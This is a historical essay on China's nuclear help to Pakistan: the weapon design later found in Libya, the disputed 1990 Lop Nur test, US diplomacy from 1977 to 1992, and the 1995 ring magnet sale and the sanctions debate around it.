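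These were unusually good sources, but they had their own purposes. Reed thinks China's scientists showed nuclear secrets to an American intelligence officer mainly because they wanted respect, but he also suggests that China wanted to deter the United States or to learn from the visitors' reactions. Reed's account and the Libyan papers do support each other on China's training of Pakistani scientists. In Shanghai in April 1990, Stillman first learned how much hospitality the Chinese had been giving Pakistani nuclear scientists in the late 1980s. In Rediff's *China tested first N-bomb for Pakistan in 1990* (2009), Reed later spoke of "massive training" and of lectures in China, which fits the coaching notes in the shopping bags.

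If the coaching lasted until the late 1980s, it continued well after Zhao Ziyang's assurance at the White House in January 1984. China had probably given Pakistan the drawings before that assurance.

### The explosion of 26 May 1990

Reed also believes that the nuclear device China set off on 26 May 1990 was Pakistan's, a modified version of CHIC-4. China tested it in a vertical shaft at Lop Nur, its test site in the western desert.

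Reed is more certain in some passages than in others. In his 2008 article, he refers at one point, without qualification, to a joint nuclear test soon after Stillman's visit. Elsewhere he writes that a Pakistani derivative "apparently" exploded in that test. His list of Chinese tests calls it a "probable" test of such a device, with a yield between 10 and 50 kilotons, most likely 10. In an interview reported by Dawn, he said "we believe" that China tested Pakistan's first bomb for Benazir Bhutto, Zulfikar's daughter, who was then prime minister.

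Reed's word "probable" suggests that he and Stillman inferred the device was Pakistani from the date, the yield and the Pakistani scientists they had heard about. Chinese scientists had told Stillman the purpose of every test, and Reed notes in his list that his comments are based on their remarks. If one of them had plainly said that the device was Pakistani, Reed would have had little reason to hedge.

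Reed's claim has some earlier support. A 1991 study by the Wisconsin Project noted reports from 1989 that China was preparing a site at Lop Nur to explode a Pakistani bomb. Those reports cannot have come from Stillman's tours, which began in April 1990. But the study, published a year after the explosion, did not claim that the test had taken place. The group was listing every damaging Chinese export it could find, so it would surely have included such a claim if its official sources had made one.

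Reed also cited the speed of Pakistan's response in 1998. India tested on 11 and 13 May, and Pakistan followed on 28 May. Reed thought Pakistan could move so fast because its bomb had already worked in a test. This argument is weak, because a country with a finished site and a stock of bombs could have tested within seventeen days whether or not China had tested one for it. Spector (1984) recorded in *Nuclear proliferation today* that Pakistan was reportedly preparing a test site as early as 1981. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website run by enthusiasts, workers had dug the tunnels at Chagai, where Pakistan tested in 1998, by 1983.

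Albright and Brannan, of the Institute for Science and International Security, wrote that Pakistan did not have much weapon-grade uranium in 1989 and 1990. A test at Lop Nur would also have used a bomb's worth of this scarce material, unless China provided the core. Pakistan would have had a reason to use its own uranium this way only if it had changed the Chinese design, because China had already shown in 1966 that the original worked.

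Mian calls the tests of May 1998 Pakistan's first and so far only series, which leaves out the 1990 explosion, but he may be counting only tests that Pakistan carried out itself. Seismic records cannot settle the question, since they show the size and place of an explosion but not who built the device. Reed's claim is possible and would explain some of the training, but the evidence for it is much thinner than the evidence that China handed over the design. The test would have flatly contradicted what China had been telling the world since 1984, though it would not have broken the NPT, which China had not yet joined.

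### A Chinese bomb or a Pakistani one

The Wisconsin Project called the Chinese design the foundation of everything Pakistan did afterwards. By its account, Pakistan began making parts to the Chinese specifications in mid-1985, tested them one by one, and then tested the whole design with a dummy core. Smith and Warrick described the uranium and the blueprint as a virtual do-it-yourself kit that considerably sped up Pakistan's work.

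Mansoor Ahmed, a Pakistani scholar who has studied the programme, and veterans of the PAEC reject this view, stressing that Pakistan's own scientists designed its weapons and proved them in cold tests from 1983 onwards. The Nuclear Weapon Archive dates the first test to 11 March 1983. Ishfaq Ahmad of the PAEC led it in tunnels in the Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha air base. Spector, who had no stake in this argument, reported in 1984 that Pakistan was believed to have been working on a weapon design since at least 1981 and probably for much longer.

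The dates favour the PAEC's claim that it had a design of its own. If the Chinese drawings arrived with the uranium in mid-1982, as A.Q. Khan's account implies, the PAEC would have had about nine months to study them, make the parts and carry out the test, which would have been very fast. The argument is weaker if the drawings came in 1981, the year Feroz Hassan Khan gives for the flight, because the PAEC would have had more time. The Wisconsin Project's dating also supports the claim, since it puts the start of manufacture of parts to Chinese specifications more than two years after the first cold test.

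Both stories could be true. A.Q. Khan, not the rival PAEC, wrote of receiving the drawings, so his laboratory could have worked from the Chinese design while the PAEC developed its own. The veterans' version also suits their side of that rivalry, since it credits the PAEC with the bomb that Khan's admirers attribute to him.

The weight of Pakistan's bomb should help show how far its designers relied on China. The Wisconsin Project reported in 1991 that Pakistan had a workable bomb of only 400 pounds (180 kilograms), less than half the weight of the device in Libya's drawings. If so, Pakistan had by then moved well beyond a straight copy of that design. But Burr writes that Pakistan had no bomb that a fighter jet could really deliver until 1995, and it's hard to see why such a light weapon would have taken so long. Either the 400-pound figure is wrong or the delay had other causes, such as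 fitting the bomb to the aircraft.

The Libyan papers are better evidence of what China supplied than of Pakistan's arsenal. David Albright, a physicist and former weapons inspector, told Warrick and Slevin that the papers did not appear to contain any information about the weapons Pakistan had built. The two reporters also wrote that Pakistan's first test in 1998 used a more modern design than the one sold to Libya. Mian, who is more cautious, thinks little is known about Pakistan's designs and that the 1998 devices may have used enriched uranium, plutonium or both. Independent seismologists put the total yield on 28 May at about 10 kilotons, close to the 12 that Reed gives for CHIC-4, but a newer weapon could produce the same yield.

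Pakistan may have relied on China's help in 1983 even though its 1998 device was more modern, since engineers often begin with a working design and improve on it. But the Chinese drawings probably did not bring the first bomb forward by much, because uranium was a bigger constraint than the design. The PAEC carried out its first cold test in March 1983, but Pakistan did not have enough uranium of its own for a weapon until at least the mid-1980s.

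The drawings were more useful to Pakistan as a check on its own work than as a plan to copy. About fifteen years passed between Pakistan's first cold test and its first nuclear test, and for most of that time it had the plans for a weapon that had already been detonated. Even if the PAEC never copied any part of it, its scientists could have compared their own calculations with a design that worked. The analysts of 1983 therefore seem to have been about right, in that Pakistan could build a bomb without China but would have had less reason to trust it.

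### The copy that reached Libya

China could ask Pakistan to return the uranium it had lent, but it could not recover the drawings in the same way because Pakistan could copy them and pass the copies on. Khan did so through a smuggling network. The Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* reports that President George W. Bush described Khan as both the network's leading scientist and its main salesman.

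Libya got little from the design. Its scientists told inspectors that they had not seriously studied the papers and had not noticed that parts were missing. Libya had no missile that could carry the device and had made minimal progress towards a weapon. Some investigators thought the missing pages had been lost, while others thought the sellers were holding them back until Libya paid more. One official thought the network had included the drawings as a bonus, "the cherry on the sundae", for a customer buying enrichment equipment.

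The drawings would have been far more useful to Khan's other customers. Albright thought that North Korea's Nodong missile and Iran's Shahab-3 could both carry the device. Smith and Warrick reported that US officials worried Khan had shared related Chinese design information with Iran. This is hard to rule out, because a government that hands over one set of copies cannot show how many others exist.

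Albright called China's conduct "irresponsible and short-sighted". In the interview that Dawn reported, Reed called the assistance shocking but not short-sighted, since it protected China's interests in the region. Reed has a point about India, but Albright's criticism fits the leak better, because North Korea, which borders China, was among Khan's customers and China had no say in what he sold there.

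China faced few public consequences for the leak. Its Foreign Ministry announced an investigation after the Libyan papers came to light. In the National Security Archive's announcement of its records, Burr wrote that Beijing would probably keep its decisions on the Pakistani programme secret. China was applying to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group at the time, and the group admitted it later that year.

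## What US intelligence knew and how Washington pressed China, 1977–1992

American officials began to worry about Chinese nuclear help to Pakistan in 1977. That July Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, reported to the White House that China was starting to offer fuel services and technical help for Pakistan's power reactor at Karachi. He wanted to tell the Chinese that Washington was uneasy. Papers published by the National Security Archive, including Vance's memorandum, show that American diplomats kept asking China about Pakistan for the next fifteen years and got denials or no clear answer.

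### From suspicion to confidence, 1979–1983

In September 1979 Charles Van Doren, of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a presidential advisory committee that he did not believe China was helping Pakistan's weapons programme. CIA analysts were less sure. Their *A Review of the Evidence of Chinese Involvement in Pakistan’s Nuclear Weapons*, finished on 7 December 1979, said that the "precise nature and extent of this cooperation is uncertain". They evidently thought there was some cooperation, even without hard evidence. Censors have removed most of the softer evidence that worried them.

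Later that month Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. In January 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Deng Xiaoping in Beijing that the United States would set Pakistan's nuclear programme aside "for the time being" and concentrate on strengthening Pakistan against the Soviet Union. Deng replied that China opposed the programme but advised the Americans not to mention it in talks with Pakistan. The conversation appears in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, a set of declassified papers with commentary. According to A.Q. Khan, Deng approved the loan of weapon-grade uranium about two years later.

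By 4 June 1982, the date of the CIA's *State/INR Request for Update of Pak SNIE*, analysts had new information, apparently from British intelligence, that China had played a "significant" part in designing Pakistan's weapons. This timing implies that either the flight from Urumqi took place in 1981, not in mid-1982 as A.Q. Khan wrote, or China had begun to help with the design before the flight.

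President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's ruler, General Zia. American intelligence had obtained drawings of weapon designs with signs of Chinese influence, and Walters showed them to Zia at their second round of talks, in October 1982. Zia denied everything and suggested that Pakistan's enemies had made up the information.

American approaches to China achieved less. On 17 December 1982 the ambassador in Beijing, Arthur Hummel, cabled a briefing for the secretary of state, George Shultz, who was about to visit. Chinese officials were saying privately that they had not helped any country develop nuclear weapons and would not. But when the Americans asked specifically about Pakistan, Hummel reported, the Chinese refused to give "an unequivocal answer" that they were not assisting its reported efforts to make a nuclear explosive. The refusal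 did not prove that China was helping, but it was a reason to doubt the general denial, since a government that had given no help could easily have said so.

A month later the US intelligence agencies completed the estimate that recorded China's promises of 1974 and 1976. They rated the transfer of a full design package as only a "possibility". The drawings that Walters had shown Zia had Chinese features, but they did not establish that Pakistan had received a complete, tested design, which may be why the analysts were so cautious.

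The estimate also covered China's sales to other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Nuclear and Missile Proliferation* (2023) quotes the estimate's finding that China had been exporting nuclear materials without safeguards since 1981, "mainly to earn hard currency". In late 1979 the Chinese government had told its ministries to start selling their surpluses, because it could not otherwise pay for its modernisation plans. According to Burr, the analysts thought Pakistan might be a special case, in which China's help rested on an alliance dating from 1963. The United States could hope to outbid customers who paid in hard currency by offering China a profitable nuclear trade, but that was unlikely to stop China from helping an ally against India.

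In a June 1983 paper, the State Department said it had "unambiguous evidence" that Pakistan was trying to develop nuclear weapons. It was confident of Chinese help with fissile material but called help with weapon design only possible. By January 1984 Paul Wolfowitz, the department's senior official for East Asia, was writing of "past Chinese assistance to Pakistan" without qualification.

### Premier Zhao's toast

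Wolfowitz used those words in a memorandum about a statement that American and Chinese diplomats had arranged in advance. China wanted American reactor technology, and the Reagan administration wanted to sell it, but US law ended nuclear exports to any country that helped another acquire the bomb. The administration therefore needed something to show Congress. China had just joined the IAEA, and Zhao Ziyang was due at the White House on 10 January.

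Zhao made the statement in his dinner toast, which the Reagan Library (1984) has published in full. He called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory but said China did not advocate or encourage proliferation. He added, "We do not engage in nuclear proliferation ourselves ..."

The English text of Zhao's statement is in the present tense and contains no promise about the future. The American embassy in Beijing nevertheless reported that Zhao had said China "will" neither engage in proliferation nor help any other nation obtain nuclear weapons, and praised this as firmer than earlier Chinese language. A reader of the cable noted in the margin that Zhao's statement did not cover future activities. The confusion may have come from translation, because Zhao spoke in Chinese, whose verbs do not change with tense. When American officials asked in private, the Chinese agreed that the statement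 also applied to the future, but the National Security Archive found that the Reagan administration never got this in writing.

In January 1985 Li Peng, a vice premier, said publicly that China "does not and will not in the future" help non-nuclear states to develop nuclear weapons. It was still unclear what counted as help. A supplier might deny that it was helping with a bomb if it had only serviced an enrichment plant, or if the customer called its device a peaceful explosive, as India had done in 1974. Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador for non-proliferation, later told Congress that the Chinese had made clear that their promise covered all nuclear explosives, which suggests that the Americans had asked for clarification.

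### Chinese technicians at Kahuta

The administration initialled a nuclear cooperation agreement with China on 30 April 1984, during Reagan's visit to Beijing. The Wisconsin Project reported that, almost immediately afterwards, observers saw Chinese scientists still working at Kahuta. It quoted an unnamed Reagan official saying the new information "raised certain questions" about how China interpreted its own policy.

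Senator Alan Cranston made the allegations of Chinese assistance public. According to *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt, 2005), a history written for Congress, he reported in May 1984 that Chinese technicians were at a suspected Pakistani weapons facility. In June he charged that China had helped to design Pakistan's weapons, according to *The Christian Science Monitor*'s *News In Brief* (1984). China's ambassador, Zhang Wenjin, said that China did not wish to reply to the charge and called the delay in approving the US-China nuclear cooperation agreement an insult.

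No intelligence report on the technicians has become public, so the claim depends on Cranston and on unnamed officials. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman who opposed the agreement, gave it some indirect support in July 1985, when he said the administration had reportedly spent a year obtaining classified assurances that the technicians had disappeared. If he was right, officials took the sightings seriously enough to want the technicians gone. He also referred to a suspected pause in China's work with Pakistan, timed to help the agreement win approval.

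Even if the technicians were at Kahuta, they may have gone there to learn about centrifuges, as Khan said Chinese engineers did. Chinese officials could then have reasoned that China was receiving assistance there rather than giving it. An American president could hardly have used that defence before Congress, because China had reportedly given Pakistan weapon-grade uranium in exchange for the centrifuge knowledge.

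### The agreement that Congress froze

Reagan held the agreement back for more than a year. In June 1985 he sent a team to Beijing for firmer assurances, but the Chinese again declined to write anything down. According to Markey, Kennedy wrote his own account of China's new policy in a classified "non-paper", an unsigned note with no official standing, and Chinese officials "reportedly nodded their assent". Markey was mocking the procedure, but James Devine, a State Department official, later confirmed to a House committee that China had promised orally to require safeguards on its exports, and that the confidential records were American summaries of what Chinese officials had said.

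China and the United States signed the agreement on 23 July 1985. It barred China from using American nuclear supplies for explosives or any other military purpose. The United States had also wanted IAEA inspectors to check those supplies, but China "adamantly refused", according to Kenneth Adelman, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agreement instead provided for visits and exchanges of information, with the details to be worked out later. Adelman still thought it would benefit American non-proliferation policy. Thomas Roberts, acting chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, accepted that the agreement met the legal requirements but told Reagan he doubted that some Chinese assurances were adequate. His memorandum was classified, and Reagan did not mention those doubts when he sent the agreement to Congress.

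None of this bound China to stop helping Pakistan. The agreement governed what China did with American goods and contained no general commitment against spreading nuclear weapons. Congress supplied the missing condition itself. Under the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-183* (1985), no American nuclear material, facilities or components could go to China under the agreement until three things had happened:

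- The president had certified that the visits and exchanges of information would effectively ensure peaceful use, that China was not in violation of the law against helping other states towards the bomb, and that the United States remained free to refuse Chinese requests to reprocess or enrich American-supplied material.
- He had sent Congress a report on China's non-proliferation record, with a classified addendum.
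- Congress had then had thirty days of continuous session to consider the certification.

The president's second certification was the difficult one. China had to provide more information about its policies, but the president also had to consider "all other information available" to the government. He would therefore have to weigh Zhao's toast and Li Peng's promise against the intelligence on Kahuta and the bomb design before certifying.

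The House passed the resolution by 307 votes to 112, and Reagan signed it on 16 December 1985. In his signing statement (Reagan Library 1985), he stressed that the president alone could decide whether to certify. Nine days earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency had sent a cable, *Pakistan-China* (1985), reporting a source's claim that Pakistan had produced an atomic weapon in early October with Chinese assistance. The agency had received similar reports and was still trying to confirm this one. The claim was probably premature, given how little weapon-grade uranium Pakistan seems to have had, but the new law obliged a president to weigh such information.

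The agreement took effect on 30 December 1985, but American companies could sell nothing under it because neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush issued the certification. After Chinese troops crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and added a further certification. Bill Clinton signed both in January 1998. For twelve years, presidents had been able to keep American reactors from China by not signing, without having to accuse it of anything.

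### Why Washington kept quiet in public

The Afghan war is the best-documented reason. American weapons reached the Afghan resistance through Pakistan, and US law made aid to Pakistan depend on its nuclear conduct. In 1981 Congress waived for five years a law barring aid to countries with uninspected enrichment programmes. From 1985 the Pressler amendment required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Publicly accusing China of giving Pakistan a bomb design would also have meant accusing Pakistan of building a bomb. The Wilson Center papers show that officials worried Congress would learn of Pakistan's purchases and cut off aid.

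*The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) reports that in August 1984 senior officials saw two options, tolerating Pakistan's nuclear work or ending the security relationship, and thought either would be "a serious foreign policy defeat". Adelman wanted Reagan to threaten explicitly to stop aid if Pakistan enriched uranium above 5%. Reagan wrote to Zia that September that higher enrichment would have the same implications for the relationship as other forbidden steps, but he did not say that aid would stop. Reagan continued to certify Pakistan. Bush refused to do so in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. The evidence of assembled bomb cores was also stronger by then, but the Soviet withdrawal very likely influenced the decision.

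The same priorities shaped a dispute over Pakistan's new F-16 fighters. In November 1982 the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, advised against fitting them with an advanced radar-warning receiver, because Pakistan was likely to let China examine it. Pakistan got the receiver after Shultz said he wanted to meet its request and supporters of the sale argued that a refusal would weaken American influence over the country's nuclear programme.

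China was itself valuable to Washington against the Soviet Union. According to the Nautilus Institute's *1984 CINCPAC China Assessment* (1984), the American commander in the Pacific reckoned that the confrontation with China tied down about 90% of Soviet ground forces in the Far East, and that China also tied down about half of Vietnam's forces along their shared border. A public quarrel over China's nuclear help to Pakistan would have put this at risk, and as far as Washington knew, China had already given most of that help.

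Washington also had a commercial motive for nuclear cooperation with China. China planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, and Kan and Holt cite an estimate that the purchases would be worth $10–20 billion. The embassy in Beijing had this market in mind in December 1982, when it recommended more nuclear cooperation in a cable that also mentioned "suspicions" of weapons-related help to Pakistan. The diplomats thought that regular dealings would give Washington a channel for influencing China's exports, an argument that suited US commercial interests but was not necessarily wrong.

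Protecting sources was another reason for secrecy, though a weaker one than it seems. The Wisconsin Project wrote that American agents had penetrated Pakistan's programme so thoroughly that they knew the catalogue numbers of some parts on order, and detailed public accusations could have ended that access. When the reporter Seymour Hersh investigated a Pakistani smuggling case in 1984, State Department officials refused to discuss intelligence with him. But Walters had shown Zia the drawings, and other officials had displayed a model of the Chinese bomb to Pakistani diplomats. Pakistan therefore already knew it had a leak, and the secrecy mostly kept information from American voters and their representatives.

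The relevant presidential records were still secret in 2004, according to the National Security Archive, so it is uncertain how much weight each president gave to these reasons. The Afghan war cannot be the whole explanation, because Washington continued to handle China's role privately after punishing Pakistan in 1990.

### What the quiet approach achieved

Defenders of the agreement had a serious case. China had applied to join the IAEA in September 1983, during the talks, and in September 1984 its nuclear minister told the agency's conference that China would ask its customers to accept safeguards. At the hearing in July 1985, Benjamin Gilman, a Republican congressman, suggested that the negotiation itself had helped bring about these steps. Stephen Solarz, a Democrat, asked what the United States would lose. China might break its word and help other countries build weapons, but it could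 help them without an agreement too, and an agreement might lead it to accept the rules.

Markey responded by asking on what basis Washington could demand restraint from Pakistan, India, South Africa or Libya if it overlooked its own standards for China. He called the result "a policy of selective proliferation".

China's exports after the toast gave Markey's side some support. According to the Wisconsin Project, China shipped 65 tonnes of heavy water to India between April and August 1984, through a German dealer and without safeguards. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and India needed it to start reactors whose plutonium would be available for weapons. American officials later learned that the dealer was preparing to ship another 17 tonnes and told the Chinese government. China still supplied 16.7 tonnes in 1987, well after its minister's promise to the IAEA. Weak control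 over exports may have been as much to blame as bad faith. French diplomats who complained about similar sales in 1981 came away thinking that each Chinese department was pursuing foreign currency in its own way, and the dealer bribed his Chinese partners in 1985. But weak control would also have made China's oral assurances less useful.

China preferred to present its nuclear relationship with Pakistan as civilian. The two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in September 1986, which Chinese officials hoped would dispel "irresponsible rumors". American analysts worried that China might find it easier to cooperate secretly behind the "smokescreen" of safeguarded projects, according to a passage quoted by the blog Strategic Study India (2017).

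Chinese officials continued to deny helping Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. In February 1989 the State Department prepared Bush to tell China's president, Yang Shangkun, that the United States was concerned about reports "over a number of years" of such help. The records do not show whether Bush raised it. On 30 May a senior Chinese diplomat told the embassy that the rumours of weapons help were false. He also denied that China was helping Pakistan with nuclear submarines, saying it was "certainly the most backward" in that technology, and added that one could even say China opposed proliferation. By April 1991 Chinese officials were describing Pakistan's nuclear programme as defensive and a check on India, while still denying any part in it. The embassy reported that they would not enter talks about the problem.

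That same month, leaked American intelligence revealed that China was secretly building a reactor in Algeria. Algeria soon said it would accept international inspection. When French diplomats later raised the subject, a Chinese official told them, "We got caught this time in Algeria, but this will not happen again." This did not reassure the French, since he might have meant only that China would hide such work better. Publicity had led Algeria to promise inspections, while a decade of private questions had not produced even an admission about Pakistan. The two cases are not quite equal, however, because Algeria had no bomb programme comparable to Pakistan's to protect.

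China's accession to the NPT in March 1992 is the strongest point in favour of patient diplomacy, but it cannot be credited to quiet persuasion alone, because Congress was withholding nuclear trade and critics were calling for trade sanctions at the time. The Congressional Research Service reports that China significantly curtailed its nuclear transfers during the 1990s, but the change was not immediate. In January 1992 American diplomats protested about a planned reactor sale to Pakistan, and in August the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Ronald Lehman, said in Beijing that Washington was "still concerned" about reports of Chinese involvement in Pakistan's weapons programme.

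Around December 1992, the State Department wrote a briefing for the incoming secretary of state, Warren Christopher, that described China's "continuing activities with Pakistan's nuclear weapons program". If that was accurate, China was violating Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had joined nine months earlier. The department proposed measures against China that would start mild and grow more severe, but censors have removed most of the details.

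## The 1995 ring magnet sale

Two or three years after China joined the NPT, a Chinese state company sold 5,000 ring magnets to A.Q. Khan's laboratory at Kahuta, which enriched uranium in uninspected centrifuges. The evidence for this sale is better than for anything China supplied in the 1980s, because the US government confirmed it publicly. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2006) quotes a January 1997 report in which the State Department said that a "Chinese entity" had transferred a large number of the magnets for Pakistan's enrichment programme.

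### What the magnets do

A centrifuge's rotor spins so fast that an ordinary bearing at each end would soon wear out. Instead, the rotor stands on a small pivot at the bottom, and magnets hold the top in place without touching it. American intelligence officials believed Pakistan wanted the Chinese magnets for these upper bearings, according to a Washington Times article. The article is reprinted in Pressler (1996), *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan*, a Senate speech by the Republican Larry Pressler.

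The order cost about $70,000, or $14 a magnet. Similar magnets are used in stereos and windscreen wipers, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* noted. But in testimony published in the U.S. Senate's *Proliferation* (1997), Robert Einhorn, the State Department official who handled the case, described the magnets sent to Pakistan as "custom-built".

The magnets were more important than their price suggests, because a centrifuge of this type cannot run without its magnetic upper bearing. If each machine needs one such magnet, 5,000 magnets would equip 5,000 centrifuges. At 2 SWU each per year, those machines would produce 10,000 SWU a year, enough for about two weapons. If each machine needs two magnets, the shipment would equip half as many centrifuges, enough for about one weapon a year.

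The sale probably added less than that to Pakistan's output. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* cites a trade journal's description of the magnets as a "future reserve supply" for Kahuta, which suggests that many were spares for existing machines. American officials also tacitly admitted that Pakistan could make the magnets itself, according to the Los Angeles Times. The sale saved Pakistan some time and trouble, but China's gift of weapon-grade uranium in the 1980s helped it far more.

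Pressler thought the purchase showed that Pakistani officials had lied when they said, as recently as 1995, that their country no longer enriched uranium for weapons. The purchase was a reason for suspicion, but a plant that enriches uranium only for reactor fuel needs the same magnetic bearings, so the magnets alone could not prove that Pakistan was making bomb material.

### From Beijing to Kahuta

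The China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation (CNEIC) sold the magnets. Iran Watch's *China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation (CNEIC)* describes the company, founded in 1980, as the import and export arm of the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC). CNNC was directly under the State Council, China's cabinet, which Premier Li Peng headed. The magnets went directly to Khan's laboratory, with no requirement for international inspection.

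Sources give different dates for the sale, partly because they refer to different events. Bill Gertz, the Washington Times reporter who broke the story, first placed it in 1995. In a later article for the Hoover Institution, he wrote that China had completed the deal in December 1994 and that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, learned of it a year later. The Congressional Research Service reported three shipments between December 1994 and mid-1995, and the State Department's 1997 report gives almost the same period. China therefore probably made the deal in late 1994 and continued deliveries into 1995. All these dates fall after the United States passed its new sanctions law in April 1994.

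According to Gertz, American diplomats quietly asked CNNC about the magnets in January 1996, and it said it had "no information". His story appeared on 5 February, the day China's vice foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, was due in Washington. Li called the sale "peaceful nuclear cooperation" rather than denying it. Ten days after the story, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China had never transferred equipment "for producing nuclear weapons" to any country. Gertz took this as a denial, but the spokesman may have meant only that magnets were not weapons equipment. In the negotiations that followed, Chinese officials would neither confirm nor deny the sale, but said that any such deal would have been a routine commercial transaction.

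### Whether the sale broke the treaty

Li's answer gave China no legal defence, because Article III.2 of the NPT requires safeguards even when specialised enrichment equipment is supplied for peaceful use, and Kahuta had none.

China's better argument was that the magnets were not on the "trigger list" of items that exporting states agree to sell only under safeguards. The Clinton administration conceded this in the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996), where McCurry, the president's spokesman, said that the magnets were "not specifically" on the list. Pressler had told the Senate that an international agreement strictly controlled their export, but the administration had good reason to make the same claim if it was true. The word "specifically" may matter, because a list can include a complete centrifuge bearing without naming the magnet inside it.

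The list does not settle the question, however, because it was the suppliers' shared interpretation of the treaty, and China did not yet belong to either of the groups that kept such lists. The treaty itself covers equipment specially made for enrichment, and magnets custom-built for centrifuges fit that description well. China could still have argued that a single component is not "equipment", but that argument would not work against Article I, which forbids helping another state towards a bomb "in any way". American negotiators told the Chinese that the sale violated the spirit of the treaty, but they could have relied on the wording of Article I.

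Gary Milhollin, the director of the Wisconsin Project, told the senators that the sale had breached both articles. The main objection is that the treaty binds China as a state, and the seller was a company. This is a weak defence under Article III.2, because a government can hardly meet its duty to require safeguards if it leaves its own nuclear trading company free to sell without them. China therefore probably breached Article III.2, whatever its leaders knew. A breach of Article I is more open to dispute, because China could argue that a state does not "assist" a bomb programme through a sale its government knew nothing about. As far as Milhollin knew, the State Department had never said publicly that the sale complied with the treaty.

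### The "willful" test

American law was stricter than the treaty in that it carried penalties. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994 had created several, three of which could have applied to the magnet sale. The Congressional Research Service describes the first two in the table, and Milhollin described the last at the U.S. Senate hearing.

| Provision | What the US government had to find | Penalty |
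|---|---|---|
| Arms Export Control Act | A country transferred a bomb design or an important component, knowing that the recipient meant to use it for a bomb | No arms export licences, government credit or bank loans, and US opposition to international loans |
| Export-Import Bank Act | A country "willfully aided or abetted" another in getting a bomb or uninspected bomb material | No financing from the Export-Import Bank |
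| Section 821 of the 1994 act | A seller knowingly and materially helped a country like Pakistan to obtain enriched uranium | The seller could sell nothing to the US government |

The debate in Washington centred on the Export-Import Bank, a government bank that helps foreigners buy American goods. A cut-off would have stopped it from financing nearly $10 billion of business in China, about 140,000 times the price of the magnets. American exporters would have borne much of the cost. Boeing and Westinghouse told the White House that sanctions would hurt them, and Westinghouse had deals pending with CNNC. James Lilley, a former ambassador to China who favoured a tough line on Chinese arms sales, called a penalty of this size "unworkable".

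Officials considered imposing sanctions and then waiving them, or penalising only CNNC. At the end of February the secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told the Export-Import Bank to suspend financing for new deals in China for a month while he sought more information. Einhorn later testified that for three months the United States had acted as if sanctions were in force and had approved no Export-Import loans to China. His testimony is hard to reconcile with a Congressional Research Service report that by mid-April the bank had approved a loan guarantee for a sale of Boeing aircraft.

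Kan describes a US government split along departmental interests. CIA director John Deutch reportedly told colleagues at the White House that someone in the Chinese government had probably approved the sale, and Defence Secretary William Perry agreed. Officials from the Commerce and Treasury departments and the trade representative's office replied that there was no solid proof. Christopher also needed China's support for talks on a Korean peace treaty, and relations were already tense because China had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan that March.

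On 10 May Christopher decided against sanctions. He accepted that a government-owned company had sold the magnets but found no proof that senior officials in Beijing knew about the sale. He concluded that there was "not a sufficient basis" for a finding against China, according to a news report archived by ibiblio. McCurry said that central authorities would not normally regulate a sale as small as $70,000 and that the United States had no information to contradict China's account.

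Officials sometimes presented this finding of insufficient evidence as a finding that no violation had occurred. At the U.S. Senate hearing, Einhorn first said the government had concluded that the sale did not violate the sanctions law. When Senator Carl Levin pressed him, he corrected himself and agreed that the government had been unable to decide whether China had acted willfully. He had explained earlier that officials needed much stronger evidence to impose legal penalties than to make an intelligence judgement.

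Christopher's decision also depended on reading "country" to mean its central leadership. Milhollin objected that governments can act only through their employees and that at least mid-level officials must have known of the sale. His stronger point concerned Section 821, which applied to the seller, so ignorance among China's leaders was no defence for CNEIC. Yet the administration did not penalise the company either. That September Congress amended the Export-Import Bank Act to cover "persons" as well as countries, so that in future a company's conduct could be enough to trigger it.

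Pakistan also went unpunished. In 1995 the administration had lobbied Congress to release more than $370 million of American military equipment to Pakistan, and in April 1996 it told Congress that delivery would go ahead. Pressler doubted that the Senate would have agreed to the release if it had known about the magnets, and he wanted to find out whether officials had known about them while they were lobbying.

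### The pledge of May 1996

On 11 May 1996, after about four months of negotiations between China and the United States, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities." In return, China avoided US sanctions.

The ministry did not mention ring magnets. The State Department said Chinese officials had privately confirmed that the policy would rule out further magnet sales to uninspected plants. According to the Congressional Research Service, China had refused repeated American requests for broader public pledges and had claimed since 1984 to require safeguards on its nuclear exports. Senator Ted Stevens wondered why a promise to follow an existing policy counted as progress.

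The pledge covered all help to uninspected plants, whether or not the item was on a list, so China could no longer defend a sale to Kahuta by pointing out that the trigger list did not name ring magnets. But it did not cover help to inspected reactors in a country that also had uninspected plants, so China could continue to build power reactors for Pakistan. It also did not prevent nuclear trade with Iran, an NPT member that the United States suspected of seeking a bomb. The agreement had no means of enforcement.

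### The furnace

Five months later, on 9 October 1996, the Washington Times reported that China had sold Pakistan a "special industrial furnace" and "high-tech diagnostic equipment" for uninspected nuclear facilities. According to Kan, the article drew on a leaked CIA report of 14 September. CNEIC was again the alleged seller. People who suspected a link to weapons noted that high-temperature furnaces can mould uranium or plutonium. The Washington Post added that the equipment was for the reactor that Pakistan was building at Khushab.

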